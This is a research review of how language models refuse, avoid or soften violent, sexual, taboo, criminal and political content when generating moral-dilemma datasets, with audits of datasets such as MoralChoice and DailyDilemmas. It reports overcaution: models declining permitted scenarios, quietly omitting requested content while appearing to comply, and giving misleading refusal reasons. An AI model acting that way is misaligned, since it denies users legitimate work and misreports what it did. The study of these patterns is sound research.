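The test is small, with one published rating for each model and level. Claude Opus 4.6 needed guidance for the mild scene and none for the moderate one, which suggests some ratings would change on a second attempt. The test also can't distinguish reluctance from poor writing. Novelcrafter describes Grok 4.3's scenes as short summaries of generally weak quality, and the model may have written them that way for reasons unrelated to safety.

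Novelcrafter published 56 ratings across sexual content, violence, abuse, bigotry and bullying. Only one is a refusal or block. In 19 cases, about a third, the model accepted the request but avoided the content, and in another 17 it needed guidance. The gap between avoidance and refusal is too large to be an accident of single ratings. A builder who counted only refusals would have missed all 19 scenes that lacked what the prompt requested.

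### Serious violence and suicide

Some of the oldest questions in ethics require a scenario that involves killing. May a soldier shoot a dying comrade who begs for it? How much blame falls on a prisoner who beats another to death because a guard ordered it? Should a friend keep a promise of silence about a planned suicide? If the scenario leaves the comrade's injury vague, the first question changes entirely, because his agony and certain death are the whole case for shooting him.

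OpenAI puts gore in the same tier as erotica, but models treat the two differently. In Novelcrafter's test, GPT-5.5 avoided even mild sexual content but freely wrote a scene with lethal violence. Novelcrafter's staff found it "surprisingly open" to everything but sex. Gemini 3.5 Flash was similar, while three other models avoided the violent scene. Novelcrafter's moderate level of violence covers gunfights and stabbings with some detail about the injuries. Novelcrafter gives no ratings for its highest level, which includes torture and dismemberment, so the test doesn't cover the violence that a builder would most expect models to avoid.

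Models were far less willing to argue for violence than to depict it. In *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten models in March 2026. Two of its seven prompts concerned violence against political leaders and institutions. One asked for a reasoned argument that such violence was justified, and the other for a satirical limerick depicting or endorsing it. The models refused 94% of these requests for countries that permit criticism of the government and 92% for countries that punish it.

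Six of the ten models refused over 97% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash refused 72% and Grok 4 Fast 73%, but they complied with different requests. Gemini justified violence 46% of the time, appealing to just war theory, the social contract and the right to revolution. Grok did so in only 18% of its answers but wrote the violent limerick in 35%.

These rates overstate how often a model would refuse to write a scenario about an assassination, because the prompts name real leaders and request an endorsement of killing them. The Board also counted replies that violence cannot be justified as refusals. Such a reply fails the task, but it is also a moral judgment that an ethicist might make. A builder who wants a case about tyrannicide would probably get fewer refusals by requesting a story about a bodyguard who has to decide whether to kill the tyrant than by requesting an argument for the killing.

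Content filters may remove violent scenarios that the model is willing to write. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, cite an earlier audit in which OpenAI's automated moderation system flagged more television violence than the programs' age ratings suggested. The Oversight Board switched off the cloud providers' additional filters for its test, so those filters did not affect its figures.

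On October 30, 2026, OpenAI announced new violence safeguards across ChatGPT, including limits on reconstructions of past mass attacks (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Tightens ChatGPT Weapons Rules for Teens and Adds Violence Safeguards*, 2026). These limits could make it harder to write scenarios based on real massacres. But most builders use the API rather than ChatGPT, and the safeguards may not apply there.

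Neither Novelcrafter nor the Oversight Board tested suicide, so there is no good measure here of how often models avoid it. Rates for murder or torture are a poor substitute, because companies worry about suicide for a different reason, which is that the person making the request may be at risk. The subject can reach a finished dataset. MoralChoice, for example, includes a case in which a mother asks her child to help her die. It is unknown how many such cases a generator drops.

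### Taboo violations that harm no one

Psychologists use some stories about offensive acts because nobody in them gets hurt. In one, two adult siblings sleep together once, use contraception, and never regret it. In another, a family eats its dog after a car has killed it. In a third, a woman who no longer wants her old national flag cuts it up and cleans the bathroom with it. If a reader condemns one of these acts, the reason must be something other than harm, usually purity or respect for the sacred. Without such cases, a benchmark can't distinguish a model that condemns only harm from one that also condemns disgusting or disrespectful acts.

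Company rules about harm mostly don't prohibit these stories. OpenAI's prohibition on sexual content applies to minors, not to adult siblings, and a scenario that merely states that they had sex is hardly erotica. The dog and the flag fall under none of the three tiers. If an American model declines to write about them, it is probably overgeneralizing from harmful requests that look similar, rather than following a rule against the subject. Under Chinese law, however, a story about a desecrated Chinese flag might count as harming the nation's image.

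None of the tests in this section covers harmless taboos. The nearest evidence is from the Oversight Board's test, in which Gemini 3 Pro declined to write flyers critical of the King of Thailand. It cited the country's lèse-majesté laws, which make it a crime to insult the monarch, although the researchers had sent the request from Australia, where such a flyer is legal. Mocking a king breaks a rule of reverence and need not hurt anyone, so it resembles the flag story. But it is also political, and the refusal does not show whether models avoid writing about incest or eating pets.

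Anyone building a set of moral scenarios that needs to include taboos should run a small trial with sexual and nonsexual taboos in separate groups, since an average over both would hide the difference between them. Models probably avoid the story about the siblings more often than the one about the dog, because only the sibling story resembles a request for erotica.

### Illegal acts

Many moral questions about crime assume that the crime has already happened. Is an accountant to blame if he launders money because a gang threatened his son? Should a drug courier warn buyers about a contaminated batch if the warning will send her to prison? May a nurse steal a drug for a patient who can't pay?

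The rules mostly target help with committing crimes. In the 2025 Spec, OpenAI restricted hazardous information and told its models to follow applicable law and not to produce illegal content. A story about a theft is legal and needs no instructions for stealing. Usage policies concern what customers do. The Oversight Board notes that Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI all tell users not to break local laws.

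Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), which took effect on November 12, combined the company's scattered rules on fake accounts, fabricated news sites and influence operations into one section on deceptive campaigns, whether political or commercial. A scenario about a junior employee whose boss orders her to run a hundred fake accounts describes such a campaign without being part of one. A model that generates scenarios has to distinguish between the two, and the filing-cabinet experiment of Xue and colleagues showed that a model can easily miss the difference.

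Companies sometimes knowingly restrict harmless answers. OpenAI's October 2026 announcement also limited what ChatGPT tells teenagers about firearms, even when the question "appears harmless", as Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*. The restriction extends to security systems. A year earlier, OpenAI had added principles for users under 18 to the Model Spec. *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* states that teen safety comes first "even when it may conflict with other goals". Few people build datasets from a teenager's account, but these limits could also affect an adult if the service misjudges their age.

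None of the tests described here gives a refusal rate for crime as a subject. Novelcrafter's categories include abuse and bullying, some of which is criminal, but not theft, fraud, drugs or perjury. Models probably avoid some crimes more than others. Hacking, fraud and drug-making involve methods that companies want to keep from users, so a scenario about them resembles a request for help committing them. Perjury and tax evasion involve methods too, but safety training sets probably contain fewer requests about them. This ranking is a guess based on how refusal training works, and a builder could easily check it by requesting fifty scenarios of each kind.

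### Politically charged cases

Politics is the best-measured of the five subjects, but also the one where the figures differ most. Political scenarios that models might avoid include a Beijing policeman who lets a protester escape, a Thai student who mocks the king even though her family may suffer for it, and a doctor who mails abortion pills to a state that forbids them.

The Oversight Board mainly tested whether models are less willing to criticize governments that punish criticism. It chose five countries that enforce laws against such criticism (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five jurisdictions that have no such laws or don't enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). For each, it picked four targets: a named leader, an office, an institution and the government in general. It sent every prompt to every model five times, in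 English, and collected 13,524 responses.

Two prompts requested critical material, a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. The models refused 14% of these requests for the permissive group and 34% for the restrictive group. After allowing for differences between models, jurisdictions and targets, the Board estimated that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for the restrictive group. The confidence interval runs from 2.75 to 27.1, so the difference is well supported, but its size is uncertain. The table gives the rates for eight of the ten models.

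| Model | Refused, permissive governments | Refused, restrictive governments |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |

("Claude Sonnet 4" is the Board's short name for version 4.5.)

If a builder requests 100 scenarios about abuses by permissive governments and 100 about abuses by restrictive ones, and the generator refuses at Claude Sonnet 4's rates, the dataset receives 84 of the first and 41 of the second. Only a third of the finished scenarios then concern restrictive governments, and a reader might conclude that the builder chose to focus on permissive ones. GPT-5.2 refuses requests about permissive governments more often than most of the other models do, but its refusals would leave the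 balance almost unchanged.

Legal risk doesn't explain every difference in refusal rates. Taiwan protects free speech, yet it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten jurisdictions. Claude Opus 4 refused 82.5% of requests about Taiwan and 47.5% of those about the other four permissive jurisdictions. The models may associate Taiwan with political sensitivity generally. The Board saw only outputs, so it could not establish causes. It suggests that weak associations from training data produce some of the differences between countries, and that later training more likely explains behavior that a model shows across all countries.

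The reasons given in refusals are not a reliable guide to which subjects a model avoids. Claude Sonnet 4 declined all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping, with the explanation that it couldn't critique him "or any other political leader", but it wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. A builder who relies on the refusal messages in a log of discarded outputs may wrongly conclude that the model avoids criticizing all political leaders.

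Most models refused requests for flyers more often than requests for limericks. This is mildly encouraging for moral scenarios because, like limericks, they aren't written for use at protests.

### Other measurements of political refusal

*AI Laws and Chatbots Face a Global Free Speech Test* (2025) announced that The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, had compared eight chatbots. Researchers sent more than 500 prompts requesting arguments and social media posts from particular viewpoints on contested political and social issues. The chatbots refused less often than in 2024. But when partners at Princeton requested posts against a given position, some models wrote posts in favor of it 22% of the time. In a moral dataset, this kind of substitution could turn a scenario meant to make the best case for a strike-breaker into one that makes the case for the strikers.

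SpeechMap, a volunteer project, measures how often models comply with requests for help with controversial speech, including satire, protest and disputed moral arguments. Its index averages the scores of all of a company's released models, with more weight on recent months. When SpeechMap introduced the index, xAI ranked first of 19 companies, Mistral second, Google seventh, OpenAI sixteenth and Anthropic eighteenth.

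The Vanderbilt ranking is very different from SpeechMap's. Grok 4 leads, but GPT-5 comes second, Claude Sonnet 4 third and Mistral Medium 3.1 only sixth. This may be partly because the think tank also reviewed terms of service and transparency reports. Judging willingness to engage alone, it names xAI, Meta and Mistral as the most open, which fits SpeechMap much better. It also rated one model per company, while SpeechMap averages over several. SpeechMap's measure is more relevant to choosing a generator, because a company's transparency reports don't affect which scenarios its model will write.

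Dai and colleagues report by far the lowest refusal rates, between 1.2% and 3.9%. They used their system, AI Watchman, to ask GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek to repeat Wikipedia text about 421 social issues. They took 401 of the topics from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, and added 20 that Chinese censors often suppress.

Models refused about 2% of political requests in one study and 94% in another. Both figures can be right, because the researchers gave the models different tasks and counted different things.

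| Measurement | What the model had to do | What the researchers counted as a refusal | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Watchman | Repeat an encyclopedia text | Declining all or part of the request | 1.2–3.9% |
| Oversight Board, critical material | Write a flyer or limerick against a government | Declining, or writing something without criticism | 14% permissive, 34% restrictive |
| Oversight Board, opinions | Answer yes or no about a leader or protest | Declining, or giving both sides without a verdict | 41% for both groups |
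| Oversight Board, violence | Justify or satirize violence against leaders | Declining, or answering that violence can't be justified | 94% permissive, 92% restrictive |

The task probably accounts for most of the spread. A model that repeats a neutral text adds nothing of its own, and Dai and colleagues chose Wikipedia because its tone should not provoke refusals. Writing a flyer means taking a side, answering yes or no commits the model to an opinion, and justifying violence means naming a possible victim. The definition also matters, since the Board's 41% would be lower if it had counted balanced responses as answers.

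Writing a moral scenario involves more than copying text but doesn't require advocacy, so if the builder needs only a description of a political conflict, the refusal rate should fall between AI Watchman's figures and the Board's figures for critical material. None of these studies tested that guess. A model can also remove content without refusing, for example by keeping the plot but moving it from Cambodia to an unnamed country.

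### Differences between models, dates and languages

What gets refused depends most on the choice of model. When asked for the same flyers and limericks about restrictive governments, two models refused no requests and Claude Sonnet 4 refused 59%. Models from the same company can also differ. Google's Gemini 3 Flash was one of the two that refused nothing, while Gemini 3 Pro refused 30%. A model's record on one subject also predicts little about its record on another. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the moderate sexual scene that GPT-5.5 avoided, but it needed guidance to write the violent scene that GPT-5.5 wrote without help.

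Refusals have fallen overall since 2024, but not steadily. Dai and colleagues found that GPT-5 refused less than GPT-4.1 on almost every topic, as OpenAI had announced. They also found unannounced changes. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 began to refuse far more text about Israel. In early September, GPT-5 started to refuse text about medication abortion, around the time that Texas legislators passed a bill against mailing the pills. The researchers note the timing but don't show that the bill caused the change. Whatever the cause, a dataset generated in July could contain abortion cases that the same prompts would no longer produce in September, even with a model of the same name.

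A model's behavior can change without retraining. xAI's Grok 4 Fast scored about 78% on SpeechMap, while the company's models usually score above 90%. After SpeechMap published the result, xAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions it adds to every conversation, and the scores of the model's two versions rose to 94.1% and 97.9%. A builder should therefore record the date of each request and any system prompt along with the model's name. OpenAI keeps past versions of the Model Spec in a public repository, according to *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, so a reader can look up which rules were in force at the time.

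A model's country of origin affects refusals more than the language of the question does, at least for Chinese politics. Pan and Xu put 145 questions on the subject to nine models, in 100 separate conversations each. When the questions were in Chinese, the refusal rate was 60% for BaiChuan, about 36% for DeepSeek, 32% for Ernie Bot and 10% for ChatGLM, compared with 0% to 2.8% for the American models. Models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the difference within a model was much smaller than that between Chinese and American models. Most of the nine date from 2023, and only DeepSeek and GPT-4o are from 2025.

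Pan and Xu think government regulation is an important reason for the gap between Chinese and other models. The gap narrowed sharply on 30 less sensitive topics, which is evidence against the explanation that Chinese models are simply weaker. ChatGLM, which refused least of the Chinese models, was released before the Interim Measures took effect. However, the study is observational, and one early model is weak evidence for a change over time.

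Models also gave inaccurate answers when they did not refuse. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. Some answers did not address the point of the question, and others were made up. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for working on nuclear weapons technology. A scenario based on that answer would describe the wrong man and raise a different moral question.

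Chinese models aren't more restrictive on every political task. In the Oversight Board's test, run on American cloud servers with the additional filters off, the two DeepSeek models refused requests for critical material about as often as Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 3 Pro. They almost never declined to give a political opinion, while Claude Opus 4 usually declined. But DeepSeek-V3 gave a favorable opinion of China in all 60 of its answers. A model like this might refuse few requests for scenarios about Chinese officials but still leave out officials who do wrong.

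## Signs of missing content in published datasets

Researchers who publish a generated moral dataset rarely discuss what it lacks, but their papers often contain clues. In a documented refusal, the researchers state that the generator declined some of their requests. In a documented exclusion, they state that people removed certain content or chose not to write it. A suggestive pattern, meaning a rare subject or a strangely mild scenario in the finished dataset, is weaker evidence because it could result from refusal training or from the seeds, the wording of the prompt, a frequency cut-off or the reviewers.

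The most useful sentences for identifying missing content are often outside the main text. In one of the papers below, the main text mentions only a "meticulous manual filtering process", and the refusals appear in an appendix. In another, the rule for removing violent content is in the ethics section. A reader with little time can start with the appendix on data construction, the prompts and the ethics statement.

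### A generator that refused extreme words

The clearest documented refusal comes from a Chinese-language dataset. For *Evaluating Moral Beliefs across LLMs through a Pluralistic Framework*, researchers took 514 words for immoral conduct from a Chinese moral dictionary, using only negative words because these had led to better dilemmas in a trial run. They then had ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) turn each word into a scenario with two options. For "sham marriage", it wrote about a divorced mother who could get free treatment for her sick child by marrying a foreigner on paper.

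When the researchers read the scenarios, they found that ChatGPT had refused some of the words, mostly "extreme or high moral intensity words, such as suicide". It had also misinterpreted 90 words or interpreted them only superficially, many of them Chinese idioms. The researchers gave both groups of words to Ernie Bot, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, and deleted some scenarios with obvious logical errors, leaving 472 scenarios.

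The paper gives a figure for the misunderstood words but not for the refused ones, and that figure can't be worked out from the final total. The dataset has 42 fewer scenarios than the list had words. If Ernie wrote a usable scenario for every word that ChatGPT refused, none of the 42 missing words were extreme. If Ernie failed on the same words, most of them may have been. The overall survival rate is about 92% either way, so it is a poor guide to what happened to the most extreme words. The dictionary grades words by moral intensity and the dataset is public, so someone with both could check whether intense words survived less often than mild ones.

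A scenario from Ernie doesn't necessarily supply the missing content. Ernie may have softened what it wrote about suicide, and the researchers report no severity ratings that would show this. Ernie also declined to answer about a third of Pan and Xu's questions on Chinese politics, so changing generators can replace one gap with another.

The replacement causes a further problem because ChatGPT and Ernie were also among the four models evaluated. The scenarios about extreme words came largely from Ernie, and most of the others came from ChatGPT. If ChatGPT judges the extreme scenarios differently from the rest, the reason could be their subject or the fact that Ernie wrote most of them. The main results pool all 472 scenarios, so they don't separate these explanations.

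Who wrote an option may strongly affect how often language models choose it. Choi and colleagues added two new options to each of 307 dilemmas, written by people for some dilemmas and by GPT-5 for others. Human participants chose one of the new options about equally often in both cases (60.4% and 62.2% of the time). Fifteen language models chose one 41% of the time when people had written them and 82% when GPT-5 had. Authorship may not be the cause, because the two kinds of options belonged to different dilemmas. Still, the difference is large enough that a dataset builder who uses a second model to fill a gap should record which model wrote each scenario.

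The Chinese dataset also shows why a word search is a bad test for grave content. In one scenario, a lawyer defends a client accused of a crime such as murder and finds evidence of the client's guilt. A search for "murder" would find this scenario, but the killing happened before the story begins, and the lawyer must decide whether to disclose the evidence. The researchers may have requested exactly this, but readers can't tell because the scenario is printed without the word that led to it. To judge whether a scenario is about killing, a reader has to look at what the person in it must decide.

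The researchers also noticed that ChatGPT kept returning to the same occupations, including company managers (54 times), police officers (39) and teachers (34). This pattern is only suggestive, and the most likely cause is an ordinary preference for familiar settings. But it could reduce the range of wrongs in the scenarios, because an office is a more likely setting for favoritism or fraud than for incest or torture.

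Reporting refusals properly, as PersonaHate did for hate speech, would take a few lines. In the Chinese study, those lines would have shown how many of the most serious words ChatGPT declined and whether Ernie replaced them.

### Content that people left out

Choi and colleagues built MoralAltDataset to test whether models can recognize alternatives to the two options in a dilemma. They reviewed the model-written scenarios and options by hand, and their ethics section lists "unnecessarily severe hateful, violent, or discriminatory content" among the grounds for removing an item. Most of the other grounds concern quality, such as contradicting the scenario or proposing something unworkable.

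The rule's effect depends on how reviewers interpret "unnecessarily". One might cut a gratuitous description of a wound from a battlefield scenario, which loses nothing of moral interest, while another might drop the whole scenario. The researchers don't define the word in that passage or say how many items they removed for this reason, so readers can't tell whether the rule changed the dataset much.

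The prompt may have removed more content than the reviewers did. About half of the dilemmas (156) began as movie plots. GPT-5-mini picked out the parts of a synopsis that contained a conflict, and GPT-5 turned them into a dilemma. The researchers told GPT-5 to write a realistic dilemma "between two defensible choices" and to leave out the consequences of each choice. A plot about a man who tortures a prisoner for pleasure has no second defensible choice unless the writer invents one. A dilemma that leaves out consequences also can't state that a choice will kill somebody.

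Honesty, privacy, autonomy and fairness are common themes in the finished movie dilemmas, while safety and security come up less often. Because many films are about violence, this may be a sign that violent content was left out. GPT-5's training could be responsible, but so could the instructions, the reviewers' rule or the choice of films.

These dilemmas are unusually easy to check because the synopses still exist. A reader can compare each dilemma with its plot to see whether a murder has become a theft. The comparison would be less conclusive than the one Zahraei and colleagues made with summaries, because Choi and colleagues told GPT-5 to reshape the plot, and a murder could be missing because of that instruction.

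People can also leave out serious cases before a model generates any text. Kucuk and Kocyigit (2023), in *Western, Religious or Spiritual*, studied which moral traditions models draw on when they justify a judgment. They wrote 100 dilemmas by hand and kept them simple and ordinary to avoid "any undue trigger of model filters for sensitive content". In one, Person A has promised to keep Person B's personal information secret but learns something that could harm B's health if it stays secret.

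They were worried about the evaluated models' filters. If an evaluated model refuses to judge a scenario, its answer is missing, so there was a practical reason to keep the dilemmas mild. But the effect on the dataset is the same as if a generator had refused, and it is harder to measure because nobody wrote the graver dilemmas and there are no discarded outputs to count. Human authorship therefore doesn't guarantee that a dataset covers grave cases.

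The exclusion limits the results to everyday dilemmas. Kucuk and Kocyigit gave the models principles from secular Western philosophy, from the Abrahamic religions, and from spiritual and mystical traditions such as Buddhism and Sufism. The models chose Western principles about 75% of the time. They might have relied more on religious traditions in dilemmas about sex, death and the sacred, where those traditions have more distinctive teachings, but the study can't show whether they would.

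The exclusion doesn't apply to the same paper's second dataset, which lists immoral or morally ambiguous acts, such as abandoning children at hospitals. Kucuk and Kocyigit started from acts that people had rated in an earlier study, had GPT-4 add similar ones, and removed those that clearly didn't belong in their category. They don't describe comparing the severity of the original acts with that of GPT-4's additions. This would be simple to do, because the original acts already have ratings and people could rate the additions on the same scale.

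### "Do not kill" in MoralChoice

MoralChoice is a rare chance to compare scenarios that different writers produced for the same rule. GPT-4 wrote the clear-cut half without examples, and text-davinci-003 wrote the ambiguous half from examples the researchers had written by hand. Scherrer and colleagues print randomly selected scenarios from GPT-4, from text-davinci-003 and from their own handwritten set, and each selection includes one for the rule "do not kill".

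| Writer | Situation | Action that breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no examples | A surgeon performs a high-risk operation on a patient with a life-threatening condition | The surgeon makes a critical mistake |
| The researchers | Kidnappers order their captive to shoot an innocent prisoner or die | The captive kills the prisoner |
| text-davinci-003, with five handwritten examples | Armed thugs surround a house and threaten to set fire to it unless the owner hands over the valuables | The owner shoots them all |

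GPT-4's scenario contains no killing, since nobody chooses to make a mistake and the text doesn't mention that the patient dies. A reader who knows how refusal training works will suspect that the model softened the content or substituted something else, but the paper's appendix suggests several other explanations.

One possible explanation for the difference between the two models' scenarios is the wording of the prompts. The researchers told GPT-4 to write "realistic" scenarios in which the worse action was still "plausible", 25 at a time and from a wide range of fields. Few people in ordinary life plausibly consider murder, and a writer who needs 25 different ways to break the rule will soon turn to cases involving surgeons. The prompt for text-davinci-003 made violent scenarios more likely. It asked for a detail that makes breaking the rule more attractive, and a gang with guns is such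 a detail.

The prompts also differed. The one for text-davinci-003 included handwritten examples, which were grim if the scenario about the prisoner is typical, while the one for GPT-4 only described the rule. The clear-cut scenarios are also shorter, with situation descriptions averaging 15 words compared with 36 for the ambiguous ones, which leaves less room for grave detail.

Editing may be the best rival explanation. The researchers had defined killing for both generators as causing "permanent loss of consciousness". When they cleaned up the scenarios, they deleted clauses that explained an action's consequences, giving "causing permanent loss of consciousness" as an example. GPT-4 may therefore have written that the surgeon makes a critical mistake and causes a permanent loss of consciousness, in which case the death was removed during editing.

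A filter for near-duplicates could have had a similar effect. In the clear-cut half, the researchers compared scenarios by the words they contained and dropped one of any pair that was too similar. If GPT-4 described stabbings in only a few ways and professional errors in many, the filter would have removed more stabbings. This is a guess, since the paper doesn't break down the deleted scenarios by rule.

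Both generators, GPT-4 and text-davinci-003, had also gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of preference training, according to the researchers' list of models. The contrast between them is therefore not between a model with refusal training and one without it. GPT-4 could be more direct, as in the scenario from the clear-cut half where the driver accelerates and hits a pedestrian.

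With so many candidates, the surgeon scenario alone proves nothing, but it is a reason to look further. The dataset may allow a better test. Annotators answered several questions about each action, including whether it would "directly result in a death". If the public files record which rule each scenario was written for, a reader can count the "do not kill" scenarios in which annotators saw no death. A high count in GPT-4's half would show that killings were often missing, but finding out why would take an experiment that changes one possible cause at a time.

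Readers should also check that a paper's totals add up, though a mismatch doesn't always mean content is missing. Scherrer and colleagues twice give the size of MoralChoice as 1,767 scenarios, but its two halves add up to 1,367. The difference of exactly 400 is probably a typing error, but someone looking for lost content could easily mistake it for 400 deleted scenarios.

For the rule against cheating, a second dataset weakens the suspicion that content is missing. The description given to the generators covers both breaking the rules of a game to gain an advantage and being sexually unfaithful. The paper's main examples of cheating are a faked foul in basketball, cards dealt from the bottom of the deck, a shortcut in a marathon and a paid-for term paper, none of which involves an affair. But most of these examples come from a list of scenarios that many models got wrong, and the researchers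 note that such scenarios often involve sports or games.

GPT-4 also wrote about affairs for *DailyDilemmas* (Chiu, Jiang and Choi, 2024), which prints two of its dilemmas on the subject. In one, a man has been cheating on his girlfriend and has sworn a friend of the couple to secrecy. If infidelity is rare in MoralChoice, the order of the two parts in the description is a more likely reason than avoidance of the subject.

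### The shortage of purity in DailyDilemmas

DailyDilemmas contains 1,360 everyday dilemmas, selected from more than 50,000 that GPT-4 wrote. GPT-4 also named the values at stake for each person in a dilemma, and the researchers sorted these values by several theories, including Moral Foundations Theory. Fairness was the most common of the five foundations, at 35%. Purity was clearly the rarest, and the other three were about equally common.

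Chiu and colleagues interpret the distribution as a sign of GPT-4's own preferences. The shortage of purity is suggestive because it fits a model that avoids sexual and taboo subjects. But GPT-4 was only one influence on the distribution. At least three other steps could have reduced the amount of purity, and a fourth makes shortages harder to see.

Each dilemma started from a short description of an action in Social-Chem-101, such as eating a food you don't like. To get dilemmas without an obvious answer, the researchers used only actions with an expected agreement of about 50% or of 75% to 90%. Acts that nearly everyone condemns, such as rape or incest, fall outside both ranges, so the researchers' rule excluded them before GPT-4 could refuse or soften them.

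The labels are another possible cause. A dilemma counted toward purity only if GPT-4's free-text list of values for it included one that belongs in that category. In one printed dilemma, a couple with money problems disagree about an abortion, and in another, a newly religious spouse wants to take the children to church every Sunday. Many readers would connect both with the sacred. GPT-4 may instead have listed autonomy, financial security and family harmony, in which case the dataset contains purity dilemmas that the count misses.

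The researchers then dropped every value that appeared in fewer than 100 dilemmas, or about 0.2% of the total, and kept 301 values. If GPT-4 had named chastity in 99 dilemmas, chastity would not appear in the list, so a small shortage can look like a complete absence. A cut-off like this is reasonable for statistics, since nobody can conclude much from a handful of cases, but it affects rare subjects most.

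Finally, the researchers sorted the dilemmas into 17 topics and drew 80 from each, which hides any existing shortage. GPT-4 may have written ten times as many dilemmas about the workplace as about crime and addiction, but the finished dataset has 80 of each. Equal counts also don't show how severe the dilemmas are. The printed example for crime and addiction is about a woman who steals from her elderly mother to pay for drugs, and 80 dilemmas of that kind would fill the topic without including any violent crime.

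The seeds and the cut-off certainly shaped the dataset, because the researchers describe them. GPT-4 may also have avoided purity, but that is a guess, and their account of the generation mentions no refusals. Somebody could check by looking up how many of the seeds concerned purity. If purity was as rare among the seeds as in the dilemmas, GPT-4 probably added little to the shortage.

The researchers' check against real life would not have shown whether grave cases were missing. They took 30 posts from a Reddit forum that collects controversial disputes, found the three most similar dilemmas for each, and judged about half of these to be similar to the post. This is decent evidence that GPT-4's dilemmas resemble the quarrels people post about, but it can't show whether the dataset lacks subjects that those 30 posts don't cover. The researchers also decided against using outside annotators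 because some dilemmas might cause them discomfort, so nobody outside the team checked the dilemmas.

Testing may have further reduced the number of purity cases. Mixtral-8x7B, one of the evaluated models, answered only about 75% of the dilemmas even after the researchers told it that it must choose. They suspect that it avoided the dilemmas about purity. Missing answers matter most for a foundation with few dilemmas, and the researchers left the rarer categories out of their main comparison of models.

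### Uneven severity in OffTheRails

A dataset can contain grave cases and still have a problem with severity. *Off The Rails*, a 2023 workshop paper by Fränken, Khawaja and colleagues, presented an early version of their method for generating dilemmas from cause-and-effect diagrams. GPT-4 wrote the stories, and the researchers didn't yet control how serious the harm was. In one story, a military strategist orders the killing of a child to get approval for a mission. In another, an urban planner demolishes a historical building to make way for a hospital. In a third, a longer school day makes kindergarten children tired.

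The killing of the child is good evidence that GPT-4 did not avoid writing about all grave harm at the time. The story mentions the killing in a few words without describing it, which may have made it easier to write, but a moral scenario often needs no more than that. The example also fits the suspicion that the careless surgeon resulted from the prompt in MoralChoice rather than from a fixed unwillingness to write about killing.

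Fränken and colleagues suggest that uneven severity may have hidden the effects they were looking for. In earlier research, people judged a harm more harshly when it was a means to an end rather than a side effect, when it was avoidable, and when somebody caused it by acting. But when 100 people rated versions of ten stories, none of these three factors had a clear effect on how permissible they found the action. The largest estimate was 0.11, for whether the harm was avoidable, and its interval ran from zero to 0.22. The severity of the harm, which five members of the lab had rated, had a coefficient of −0.57.

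Their analysis supports this only in part. When they took the severity ratings into account, the estimate for avoidable harm stayed at 0.11, and its interval now just excluded zero. The other two factors still had no clear effect. Uncontrolled severity is thus a plausible reason for the failure, but ten stories may also have been too few.

Still, the result shows how softening could mislead a researcher who isn't studying severity. If a generator readily writes about a death as a side effect but tones it down when a character kills someone as a means to an end, the stories about means will contain milder harms. Readers would judge them more leniently, which could cancel the very difference the experiment was meant to find. Nothing suggests that GPT-4 did this here, and the killing of the child is in fact a means. But severity differed more between the two kinds of stories than the size of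 the benefit did. The quality check would not have caught such a pattern, since the two expert reviewers judged whether each story had the right structure and tested the intended behavior.

The later restriction to mild harms, described above, made the experiment cleaner, but it replaced an accidental mixture of severities with a documented exclusion of severe harms. Those stories therefore can't be used to study how models judge the killing of a child, for example.

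### How reuse passes on a gap

A gap in a dataset often goes unnoticed until somebody tries to use the dataset for a new purpose. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* set out to compare a questionnaire about the five moral foundations with the advice that models give in dilemmas. The comparison needed dilemmas for every foundation, but DailyDilemmas had too few for purity and authority.

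The shortage of authority shows that a subject can be scarce in a generated dataset even when models don't avoid it, which matters for interpreting the shortage of purity. Authority covers matters such as obeying a parent or standing up to a boss, and no company trains its models to avoid these. Chiu and colleagues had also found authority about as common as most other foundations. Perhaps few of the dilemmas had a clear action for or against authority, which the new study required.

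To fill both gaps, the researchers searched two Reddit advice forums for the 50 posts closest in meaning to each of the questionnaire's statements about purity and authority, such as "Chastity is an important and valuable virtue". GPT-4o then condensed the posts into short dilemmas modeled on five examples from DailyDilemmas, and one researcher removed those that were off topic or badly converted.

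This is a sensible repair, and the researchers describe it openly. But the new material also passed through a generator, and GPT-4o could have softened posts while condensing them. The examples probably also pulled the new dilemmas toward the tone of DailyDilemmas. The source now differs by foundation too, since the purity and authority dilemmas are based on real people's posts, while GPT-4 invented those for care, fairness and loyalty. If a model gives unusual advice on purity, the reason could be the topic or the use of Reddit posts. The Chinese dataset has the same weakness, except that the differing source is Ernie rather than Reddit.

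By this point the material had gone through several selections. Reddit users posted about their lives, Social-Chem-101 turned such posts into short descriptions of actions, Chiu and colleagues kept the actions on which people disagree, GPT-4 wrote dilemmas about them, and the new study chose the dilemmas with a usable action. Each selection was reasonable for its purpose, but a subject that lost half its cases at each of three steps would end with an eighth of them, and no single paper would report a loss that large.

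Rewriting an existing dataset keeps its subjects even when every sentence changes. The other half of MoralAltDataset consists of 151 dilemmas from AIRiskDilemmas, the collection of dilemmas for AI systems. GPT-5 reworked the options, and Choi and colleagues told it to preserve the original intent and use at most 25 words per option. A generator following such instructions can still soften an option, but it isn't supposed to add a subject that the original collection lacked.

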